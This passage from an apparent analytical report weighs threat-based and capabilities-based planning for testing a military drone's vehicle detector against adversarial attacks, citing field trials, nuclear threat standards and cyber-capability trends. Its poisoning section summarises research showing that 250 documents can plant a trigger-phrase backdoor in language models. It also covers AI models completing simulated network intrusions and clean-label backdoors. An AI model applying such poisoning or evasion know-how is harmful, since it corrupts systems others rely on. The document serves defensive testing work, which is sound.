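| Roof sheet designed on a captured drone's model | The scene | The whole model | One drone, two engineers, one month |
| Clean-label backdoor | Training pictures, then the scene | Which collection the developers use | Four engineers, nine months |
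| Replacement of the model file | The model | Where the file is and how the drone loads it | Six engineers, eight months |
| Sabotage by a developer's employee | The model or its code | The developer's procedures | One recruited insider |

The team then removes any attack that exceeds its capability ceiling. If the ceiling is again one captured drone, ten engineers and a year, with no insider, the team removes only the last attack.

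The remaining attacks need sorting, because several may exploit the same weakness. In their diagram, Vassilev and colleagues group attacks that need the same capabilities to reach the same objective. That is a useful first sort, but it would put the tarpaulin with the roof sheets, since all three require only control of the scene. The team would do better to group attacks that one repair would stop. Training the detector on printed patterns might defeat both kinds of roof sheet, but it wouldn't help the camera see through a tarpaulin.

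Finally, the team tests one attack from each group before testing a second from any group. It uses any remaining days to test more attacks from the groups that would do the most harm.

### Assuming the enemy knows the system

Cryptographers have long planned for an enemy who knows how their system works. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers, including that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can easily change, had to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He called this assumption pessimistic but realistic, since users should expect an enemy to find out about their system eventually.

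The rule rests on a judgment about capability, so a cryptographer who follows it doesn't need to know whether a particular enemy is trying to steal a cipher machine. The rule seems to suit a drone that flies over enemy territory, because the enemy may well shoot one down and study it.

An army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys, but a detector has no equivalent of a key. If every drone carries the same model, the parameters from one aircraft reveal how the detectors on all the others work, and developers would have to retrain and retest the model to change that.

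Cryptographers can also prove that some ciphers are secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning methods, and that researchers have started to prove limits on what common defenses can achieve. Even a good detector may fail a test against an enemy who knows everything about it, while a good cipher can pass a test against an enemy who knows everything except the key.

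### Six tiers of attackers

A team can consider attackers at several levels of capability instead of assuming one very capable attacker. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisers, divides cyber attackers into six tiers by skill and resources. It recommends a different response to each pair of tiers.

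| Tiers | What the attackers can do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Exploit known weaknesses, often with other people's tools | Ordinary defenses, done properly |
| III and IV | Discover new weaknesses | Defenses, plus measures such as plans to limit the damage |
| V and VI | Spend years and billions of dollars creating weaknesses in well-protected systems | Deterrence as well, because full defense is impossible |

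The task force's example of the top tiers is a Soviet operation against American typewriters. Between 1976 and 1984, 16 modified IBM machines reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. A hidden device in each one transmitted nearly every keystroke to a Soviet listening post. The Americans learned of the operation only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them off. If the Americans had ranked attacks by how often they had seen each kind, they would have put this one near the bottom while it was succeeding.

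According to the Defense Science Board, even top-tier attackers usually use the least advanced technique that will work, partly to keep their best ones secret. The Pentagon's own red teams, small groups with little time and tools from the internet, typically disrupted military exercises so badly that the exercises had to be restarted without the cyberattack. A team testing a drone should therefore try simple attacks early, because a capable enemy won't need anything better if a tarpaulin or a downloaded hacking tool defeats the system.

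The tiers also overlap, because a government may pass advanced techniques to a militia or criminal group that works for it. A group's own budget can therefore be a poor guide to what it could do.

The task force thought protecting every system against the top tiers would be "unaffordable for the nation". It suggested choosing a few essential forces, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and isolating them from the rest. The Pentagon could divide its test money in a similar way, allowing more for a system that picks targets for weapons than for one that counts trucks in a depot.

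### The ceiling in nuclear security

Nuclear regulators have a formal version of the capability ceiling called the design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a nuclear site's guards, fences and computer defenses must be able to stop. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment*, US nuclear power plants must defend against the attackers in these descriptions, and the commission maintains the descriptions as part of deciding how much protection is enough.

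The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) includes a model form for describing potential attackers. It has spaces for their number, funding, weapons and tools, whether they are willing to die, and whether an insider helps them. A drone team could write a similar form with spaces for how many engineers, months and captured drones the attackers have, how much computing power they have, and whether insiders help them.

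Officials start with intelligence, but the IAEA tells them to also consider credible capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. They also have to judge an attacker without counting the site's existing defenses. If they counted those defenses, the operator might later remove one that the official threat no longer seemed to require. For the same reason, a drone team shouldn't drop the backdoor attack just because the developers say they inspect their training images.

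Officials may still exclude an attacker who has the means but neither the motive nor the intention to attack. But the IAEA urges caution if the attacker is highly capable, and asks officials to consider how good their evidence is and to record their reasons. The resulting design basis threat is a standard for designing and judging protection, which officials derive partly from threats. The IAEA's explainer *Design basis threat helps strengthen physical protection systems* describes it as "not intended to be a statement about actual, prevailing threats".

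They also adjust the standard for policy reasons. They usually raise it to allow for gaps in the intelligence, and may lower it because of cost. In a weapons program, a manager who wants a good test result could argue for a weak hypothetical attacker. Under the IAEA's guidance, site operators can comment on the cost, but a government authority makes the final decision. A drone program could likewise let someone other than its manager set the standard.

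At a nuclear site, the government takes the main responsibility for stopping attackers above the ceiling, and the operator may help. If the drone team's ceiling excludes insiders, the program should similarly name the office that will deal with a disloyal engineer, so that someone is still responsible for that attack.

### The trouble with one all-knowing attacker

A busy team might skip the tiers and test only against a white-box attacker, because a drone that can withstand someone who knows everything about it should also withstand someone who knows less. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reasons to study white-box attackers are to test a system against the worst case and to evaluate defenses.

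The reasoning is sound up to a point. Let $A(K)$ be the attacks available to someone with knowledge $K$, and let $H(a)$ be the harm from attack $a$. If a second attacker has the same access and resources but more knowledge, $K'$, that attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and do everything the first one could. So

$$\max_{a \in A(K)} H(a) \le \max_{a \in A(K')} H(a).$$

But adversaries also differ in what they can alter. Someone who knows every parameter of the model may be unable to alter its training pictures, so a white-box test with roof sheets doesn't show whether the detector contains a backdoor. Treating that test as if it covered every attack repeats the mistake of the bounding threat, the single demanding enemy that planners once hoped could represent all the others.

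The inequality also concerns the worst attack that exists, which may be worse than any the team finds. A team with full knowledge of the model could spend its whole budget refining a roof sheet and never discover that mud on the roof works better.

A third difficulty arises when the detector fails the test. Suppose the team is comparing two detectors and measures how often each one misses a truck:

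| Attacker's knowledge of the model | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95% | 95% |
| The type of model only | 70% | 30% |
| Nothing | 40% | 10% |

A team that tests only against the all-knowing attacker would rate the two detectors equally bad. A commander choosing between them would also need to know that Detector B is much better against every other attacker.

If testers also gave the imaginary attacker every other advantage, including an insider, unlimited money and control of the training data, they would cover more attacks, but hardly any system would pass. The IAEA warns officials against simply combining the most extreme features of different attackers, and asks for a combination that could realistically occur. A drone team could describe three or four realistic attackers. One might have a captured drone and good engineers but no access to the training pictures,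 while another might have planted pictures in the training data years ago without ever seeing the drone.

### A list with no end

Critics of capabilities-based planning object that nobody can list everything an enemy could do. Vassilev and colleagues describe the range of effective attacks as wide and rapidly changing, and don't claim that their own catalog is complete. Attacks can also be combined, and six attacks make 15 possible pairs. For example, an intruder might raise the score that the detector needs before it draws a box, so that crews on the ground can use roof sheets that would otherwise be too weak to work.

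Grouping attacks makes the list more manageable. Researchers may publish hundreds of new printed patterns, but all of them require control of what the camera sees, and many exploit the same weakness. The number of ways into the drone grows much more slowly than the number of attacks, but it does grow. For example, a team that adds a language model to summarize the drone's reports would have to add prompt injection to its list.

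A fixed test budget also limits how many attacks the team can test, which is why Davis made a budget part of his definition of capabilities-based planning. The limit addresses the complaint that the team would have to prepare for everything, but it doesn't determine which attacks to leave out.

### Worst cases and probability

Other critics worry more about how people choose from the list. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. In one experiment he discussed, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was \$7 for a 1 percent chance and only \$10 for a 99 percent chance. For the same chances of losing \$20, the typical answers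 were \$1 and \$18.

A test team could make the same mistake. An officer who imagines a drone mistaking a school bus for a tank may want to spend every remaining day testing decoys, no matter how hard it would be for an enemy to cause that error.

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied a cost-benefit test to worst-case thinking about terrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They asked how often attacks would have to happen for a security measure to be worth its cost. If $C$ is the yearly cost, $L$ is the loss from one successful attack, and $R$ is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, the break-even number of attacks a year is

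$$n = \frac{C}{L \times R}.$$

They estimated that the United States was spending about \$75 billion a year more on homeland security than before September 2001. If the extra spending removed 45 percent of the risk and each attack would do \$100 million of damage, it would be worthwhile only if it dealt with about 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day.

A team can also use the formula without a precise estimate of probability. Suppose testing for the backdoor and repairing what the tests reveal costs \$400,000 and halves the risk of a successful attack, which would cause \$40 million of harm during the drone's first year. The break-even probability is 0.4 / (40 × 0.5) = 0.02, so the work is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that year that would succeed without it is above 2 percent. Intelligence officers may be unable to say whether the chance is 5 percent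 or 30 percent, but either would justify the work. If the harm were only \$1 million, the break-even probability would be 80 percent, and the team could probably skip testing for the backdoor.

The backdoor may pass this test and still not deserve a place in the schedule, because testing another attack might reduce harm more for the same money. A team with a fixed budget has to compare attacks, and to do that it has to assume something about how likely each one is, even if nobody writes down a number. If the team divides its days by harm alone, it in effect treats every attack under the ceiling as equally likely. That may be reasonable when nobody knows anything about the enemy's plans, but otherwise it wastes information.

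### How quickly a ceiling goes out of date

A ceiling that is sensible when the team sets it may be too low by the time the drone enters service. The IAEA suggests reviewing nuclear threat assessments every 12 to 18 months, but that may be too slow for attacks that depend on breaking into computers, because AI systems are getting better at this very quickly.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how long a human expert would take to do the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially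 exceeded both trends.

If the doubling time is $d$ months, task length grows by a factor of $2^{m/d}$ over $m$ months. With a doubling time of 8 months, it would grow about 3-fold in a year and 5-fold in 18 months; with a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would grow about 6-fold and 14-fold over the same periods. AISI cautions that its trend is not a forecast. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests could barely measure those models. AISI also limited how much computing the models could use on each task, so the results understate what they can do.

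AISI has also tested the models on simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the models started with access to the network and nobody was defending it, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-guarded military system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills are increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in AI. If so, a test team that watched only for new hacking tools would get too little warning.

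Weaker attackers may soon get similar help. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor private copies or take them back. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated \$46 with GLM-5.2, an open model, and about \$85 with the closed model it roughly matched. AISI doesn't claim that open models will catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly.

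In September, OpenAI (2026) said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could find previously unknown security flaws if it had the right tools and access. The Defense Science Board had used that skill in 2013 to distinguish its middle tiers from its bottom ones. The security company Irregular tested the model with OpenAI and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

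These findings suggest that an enemy may need fewer skilled people for the attacks in the drone team's table that involve reaching the model file, altering a software library or breaking into the database that receives the boxes. They give little help in judging whether a roof sheet will survive rain or whether an enemy can capture a drone. The team may also need to reassess poisoning, because AISI reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested poisoning might be easier than people had believed.

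A ceiling of "ten engineers and a year" is ambiguous unless the team also says which AI tools the engineers have. The team should date the ceiling and list events that would prompt a review, such as the release of a much stronger open model or the loss of a drone. The IAEA likewise allows for reviews outside the normal schedule when attackers show unexpected new abilities.

The team can also allow for attackers becoming more capable. For new nuclear sites, the IAEA suggests that governments consider planning for stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, because adding defenses later can be expensive. If the drone will enter service two years after its tests, the team should set the ceiling for the attackers it may face then. A higher ceiling puts more attacks on the list, but the team has the same number of days to test them.

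## What has been shown in laboratories and seen in the field

A test team relies on research about attacks whichever rule it follows. It needs to know which attacks work in order to list what adversaries could do, and it needs some idea of which are worth an enemy's trouble in order to estimate what they will do. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on computers, in which researchers play the attacker and choose how much the attacker knows. Outdoor trials and records of real attacks are much scarcer, and in many of them crude methods did better than sophisticated ones.

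### The attacker that researchers imagined

In the standard laboratory attack, researchers start with a picture that a model labels correctly and look for a small change that makes the model label it wrongly. If $x$ is the picture, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ measures how wrong the model is, they look for the change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

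The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change $\delta$ small, ideally too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually find $\delta$ using gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the model's error. An attacker needs the model or a similar one to compute them.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would need to attack a system with invisible changes. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers about defenses, but no convincing example of a real system that an attacker could fool only with such changes. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, evade copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

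Researchers often justified their work with the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks down signs, so the car's designers have to prepare for missing ones anyway.

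This criticism matters under both planning rules. A capabilities-based team that took its list of attacks from the research would leave out the bag and the fallen sign, because the research's standard rules give the attacker too little freedom. A threat-based team would rank both well above the subtle sticker, since Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a motivated attacker would choose the harder method.

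They also warned that many published results were unreliable. Later researchers had shown that 18 proposed defenses were weaker than first reported. One warning sign is that a defense appears to hold up better against an attacker who knows the model than against one who doesn't. Since extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, the testers probably missed a stronger attack.

### A Jeep, a drone and a printed pattern

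In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the Defense Department, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined American forces searching for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. AI models search all three kinds of data, and people check whatever the models detect. The enemy wants the models to miss the asset. Because the enemy isn't a particular country, the study is evidence about what an enemy could do, not about what China or Russia intends.

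The researchers left out decoys. They also left out attacks that alter data inside American networks, and noted that an enemy with that much access could do more destructive things.

The first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about the model. The target was a small model trained to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it was right 73 percent of the time. It was attacked five times, and the attacker had different information each time.

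| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 8% |
| The training pictures and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker with neither the pictures nor the model's design built a substitute model, designed the attack on it, and cut accuracy from 73 percent to 18 percent. With the exact model, an attacker lowered accuracy by only another 10 points. Based on these figures, an enemy that can train a reasonable substitute might gain little by copying the drone's model.

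However, the experiment's conditions favored the attacker. The attacker could change every pixel, and the pictures were very uniform, which may have made it unusually easy to build a similar model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon run the same kind of test on its own models. They also advise protecting model parameters and training data, although they describe the attacker's gain from knowing such details in their experiment as minor.

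One defense they tried gives another reason not to test only against an attacker who knows everything. Developers could split their training data into three parts, train a model on each, and switch to a spare if an enemy stole the one in use. But each model learned from only a third of the data. Against an attacker who had stolen nothing, these models were right 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data.

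In the second experiment, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with thick foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patterns with complete knowledge of the three detectors they wanted to fool. In computer tests, the patterns cut detection almost to zero.

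Outdoors, the patterns worked only up to about 100 feet. At that height, they could make a detector treat the Jeep as two separate objects, but any higher and the camera couldn't resolve them clearly. The researchers concluded that an enemy would need patterns the size of football fields to fool surveillance aircraft at realistic distances. Patterns that large might be possible for something that rarely moves, but not for a truck.

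The trial was small and the detectors weren't ideal. None had a category for Jeeps, two weren't designed for deserts, and one often labeled the Jeep as a building. The 100-foot limit also depends on the camera and the size of the pattern. Woo and Lee filmed their printed patterns from about 40 meters (130 feet) up at one site and 60 meters (200 feet) at another, in sun and shade, with both parked and moving cars. They found that roof sheets were more robust than strips around the car at heights where RAND's patterns had already failed. Testers of a low-flying drone therefore can't assume that 100 feet is a safe height, though RAND's conclusion is more persuasive for an aircraft at 25,000 feet.

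Zhang and colleagues also argued that hiding from video is harder than hiding from a single picture. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 99 percent of frames. The detector would still find the truck about once in every

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100 \text{ frames},$$

or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They thought this was enough for software to track the truck. But as they acknowledge, the calculation assumes that an error in one frame has no connection with an error in the next. Successive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 30 frames in each second succeeded or failed together, the average wait would be 100 seconds, which could be long enough for the truck to drive under some trees.

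Before this trial, a capabilities-based team might well have put printed patterns near the top of its list because they worked so well in computer tests. A threat-based team that knew of no army using them would have put them lower. The trial seems to support the lower ranking, but it did so by measuring capability and showing that the attack was harder to carry out than the computer tests suggested. A capabilities-based team could also have learned this by testing one pattern outdoors early on.

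### Radar images and voice recordings

The imaging radar in the RAND study builds a picture from reflected radio waves, so a printed sheet wouldn't fool it. The researchers instead simulated metal reflectors, about a foot wide, placed on vehicles. These lowered a detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors placed at random elsewhere in the scene had no effect.

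The researchers then retrained the detector on pictures that included reflectors, and its score recovered to 56. Reflectors also appear as bright spots, which might prompt someone to look more closely. An enemy with the right transmitter could instead add false objects to the radar picture and fool human analysts too, so it would have little reason to fool only the model.

The radio-signal tests used a model that recognizes people by their voices, with recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared a sophisticated attack, which adds calculated noise that people can barely hear, with three simple changes to the recording.

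| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times a second the recording captures the sound. Reducing it by 10 percent did significant damage, though a listener wouldn't notice the difference. The sophisticated attack was also impractical, because it required complete knowledge of the model and stopped working when the researchers sent the recording by radio.

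The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated attack, which other researchers had designed to fool programs that turn speech into text. On that task, it made a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". Zhang and colleagues also noted newer attacks on voice recognition that needed much less knowledge of the target system and had worked 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air. Those tests usually took place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone, but the researchers thought such attacks might be getting close to practical use.

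Either rule would have ranked static and poor sound quality high. Any enemy with a radio can produce them, and both also occur by accident. A team that chose its tests from the most impressive research papers could have overlooked them.

The researchers recommended combining several sensors, because an enemy would then have to fool all of them at once, but the combination can also fail. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time. A team testing a drone with color and thermal cameras would therefore need to test how the software combines the two, as well as each camera on its own.

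Zhang and colleagues draw on both planning rules in their advice to the Pentagon. They tell it to ask whether an enemy wants to interfere with a mission, what the enemy could plausibly do, and what that would cost. They also recommend reproducing published attacks to find out which ones matter in practice. They had failed to reproduce some themselves, which led them to suspect that other researchers had published only their best examples.

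Selective reporting can make a weak attack look strong. If an attack works in one outdoor trial out of five, and researchers film ten trials but publish only the best, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 percent. Readers would probably see a successful attack and could not tell that it usually fails. This problem especially affects teams that list attacks by capability, because they rely on such demonstrations to decide what is possible.

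### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported incidents involving AI, and found none caused by the calculated changes that researchers study. If sophisticated attacks were common, records of crime and accidents should include some.

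The researchers then asked a security company for data from a model that detects phishing pages, which impersonate a bank or other business to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers looked closely at a few of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

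The sample contained only pages that the model classified with low confidence, so any page it confidently but wrongly classified as harmless would never have reached the researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet prove the claim in their title.

In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. An enemy in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's method, although researchers who count only queries would call it less effective.

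Research papers rarely include such costs. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attackers' time.

Like the Defense Science Board, Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers choose the cheaper way to get what they want. They added that defenders prioritize the most likely threats. Setting priorities this way resembles threat-based planning but doesn't require a detailed profile of one enemy. A team that knows little about the enemy's plans can still roughly estimate how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with the cost of the alternatives.

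*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with models that detect intruders on computer networks, cites the 2022 paper for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. Because this repeats the earlier finding, a test team can't use it to judge whether attackers have changed their methods since.

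Many researchers also still assume a very well-informed attacker. Of the attacks collected for *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, 52 percent assume complete knowledge of the model. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while the people who build and run these systems worry most about poisoning and model theft. The same paper cites evidence that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many of those people realize. This is compatible with the 2022 findings, since frequent attacks can still be unsophisticated.

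The number of papers about an attack, like the number of entries in ATLAS, is a poor guide to how dangerous the attack is. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the papers cited in surveys. One survey, on attackers who can't see inside a model, cites 172 papers on attacks and 5 on defenses. Another, on models with mathematical guarantees against small changes, cites 19 on attacks and 162 on defenses. The counts depend on each survey's topic and on what researchers choose to study.

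### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Poisoning is harder for both rules to handle, because experiments suggest it is easier to carry out than researchers once thought, and successful attacks may leave no visible trace. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

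Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

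The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the models' text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably damaged text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

The largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them made up

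$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training data. If an attacker really needed 0.1 percent, the same model would have required about 155,000 such documents.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

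Souly and colleagues didn't carry out a complete attack, because they added the documents to the training data themselves instead of getting them past a developer's filters. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text as evidence that an outsider could do so. They also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

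The backdoors were also simple, making a model write gibberish or change language. Making it leave one armored brigade out of an intelligence summary might take more documents. The largest models in the experiment were small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the pattern may not continue at larger sizes.

Even before this study, a capabilities-based team would have ranked poisoning high if its developers used text from the open web, while a threat-based team that knew of no real poisoning attacks would have ranked it low. The threat-based team now has a reason to reconsider, because an attack that takes 250 documents is easier to try, and probably harder to spot, than one that takes 155,000.

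The drone's vehicle detector learns from labeled pictures instead of text, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to it. Still, the developers shouldn't dismiss the yellow-square backdoor just because their picture collection is very large. They would have to run a similar experiment on their own detector to find out how many altered pictures the backdoor requires.

Public records are unlikely to show how often poisoning happens, since developers may never notice a backdoor. Model copying is sometimes easier to notice, because a company that offers a model online can see when an account sends an unusual number of queries. But the drone's developers couldn't see the queries an enemy sends to a captured aircraft.

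### Painted trucks and tires on bombers

Armies have also tried to deceive image recognition in combat. Around the end of May 2026, pictures of Russian military trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes appeared on social media. At the time, Ukraine was using drones to attack Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometers behind the front. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* said the paint was meant to confuse the drones' AI.

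The stripes resemble the "dazzle" camouflage painted on British ships in the First World War to make it harder for submarine crews to judge the ships' course and speed. Russian soldiers may be exploiting a different weakness, since few of a detector's training pictures would show a truck striped like a zebra. The painters need only make a truck look unlike those in the training pictures, which they can do without a copy of the model or its gradients. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the tactic might be more effective than many people realize.

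The striped disguise makes a truck easier for people to see than green paint does. Независен Весник's *Нови бизарни руски тактики се шират низ бојното поле*, a report from a Macedonian news site, points out that the stripes therefore make sense only far from the front, where human observers are less likely to spot the truck. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed program for battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes a strike. The operator may never look at a truck that the software misses, but the stripes could make it easier to find if the operator does look.

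Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Developers can retrain the detector, but he thinks they would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Photographs already show one truck with swirls instead of stripes. Независен Весник suggests that Ukrainian programmers could also teach the software to treat stripes as a sign that a truck is probably Russian.

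This resembles the contest over radar in the Second World War, which Zhang and colleagues used as a guide to attacks on AI. In their view, the side that notices an attack and responds faster gains the advantage. A software update may take only hours, but noticing the attack can take much longer, because a detector gives no warning when it misses a truck. A test team could spend some of its budget testing how soon operators would realize that the drone was missing vehicles.

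In 2023, images showed valuable Russian planes with car tires laid across their wings. RFE/RL describes this as an earlier attempt to hide a recognizable pattern. The images alone don't prove that purpose, since the tires might also have been meant to protect the wings, and they don't show whether the tires caused any weapon to miss its target.

Both rules would have given a test team good reason to try unusual paint before the striped trucks appeared. Paint is cheap, so a capabilities-based team would have included it even if it assumed an attacker with very few resources. A threat-based team could have pointed to the tires, and to the improvised cages and log armor that Russian crews had already added to their vehicles. Neither rule would have led a team to predict the stripes themselves. A team that had read the research on printed patterns and tested only computer-designed ones would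 have been the most likely to miss them.

Nobody has published good evidence that the paint works. Независен Весник calls the question open, and a social media post it reproduces claims that Ukrainian drones also use thermal cameras, which paint wouldn't fool. A threat-based team could now rate the chance of an attempt as high, but it would still have to paint a truck and fly a drone over it to estimate the chance of success.

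The Ukrainians probably know more than they have revealed. The Brave1 spokesperson said that the Russians were constantly testing new camouflage and that his side kept adapting, but he wouldn't discuss specifics. Ukraine has no wish to encourage the Russians to paint more trucks if the paint works, and may be happy to let them continue if it doesn't.

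## The two rules applied to one test budget

A test team has to set its schedule before it has good evidence about most attacks. The following example shows how much that schedule depends on the rule for choosing attacks. It uses the same imaginary drone with the vehicle detector, and all the numbers are invented.

### Six attacks and ten weeks

The team has ten test weeks and a list of six attacks, all within its capability ceiling. For each attack, it has estimated how long a test would take, the chance that an enemy uses the attack in the drone's first year, and the loss that would follow, on a scale from 0 to 100. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss.

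| Attack | Weeks to test | Chance of use | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 3 | 0.80 | 20 | 16.0 |
| Sensor dazzling | 2 | 0.40 | 15 | 6.0 |
| Printed patches | 4 | 0.12 | 40 | 4.8 |
| Tampered model update | 3 | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Model theft, then tailored evasion | 4 | 0.05 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Poisoned training data | 5 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **21** | | | **43.8** |

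The printed patches are the roof sheets from earlier examples, and poisoned training data includes the yellow-square backdoor. Dazzling means shining a laser or a bright lamp into the camera. In a tampered update, the enemy alters a new model file before the ground crew loads it onto the aircraft.

We assume that testing an attack always leads to a repair that removes all the loss from that attack, and that a half-finished test removes none of it. All six tests would take 21 weeks, so the team can finish only some of them.

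### Four schedules

A team that chooses tests strictly by how likely each attack is would test decoys first, then dazzling, then printed patches. Those tests take nine of the ten weeks, and no other test fits in the last week. This is a crude form of threat-based planning because it ignores how much harm each attack would do.

A team that uses likelihood-consequence scores looks for the schedule that removes the most expected loss. Let $p_i$ be the chance of attack $i$, $L_i$ its loss and $w_i$ the weeks its test takes, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the team tests it and 0 if not. The team chooses the $x_i$ to

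$$\text{maximize } \sum_i p_i L_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_i \le 10.$$

With six attacks there are only 64 combinations, so a spreadsheet can check them all. The best combination is decoys, dazzling and the tampered update, which takes eight weeks.

The most extreme form of capabilities-based planning is to plan for the worst case. A team that does this ignores how likely each attack is and makes the largest untested loss as small as it can. It tests poisoning and the tampered update, which carry losses of 100 and 90. Model theft would be next, but it can't be tested in the two weeks that remain, so the team tests dazzling instead. The three tests also happen to cover three different places an enemy can attack: the training pictures, the model file and the camera.

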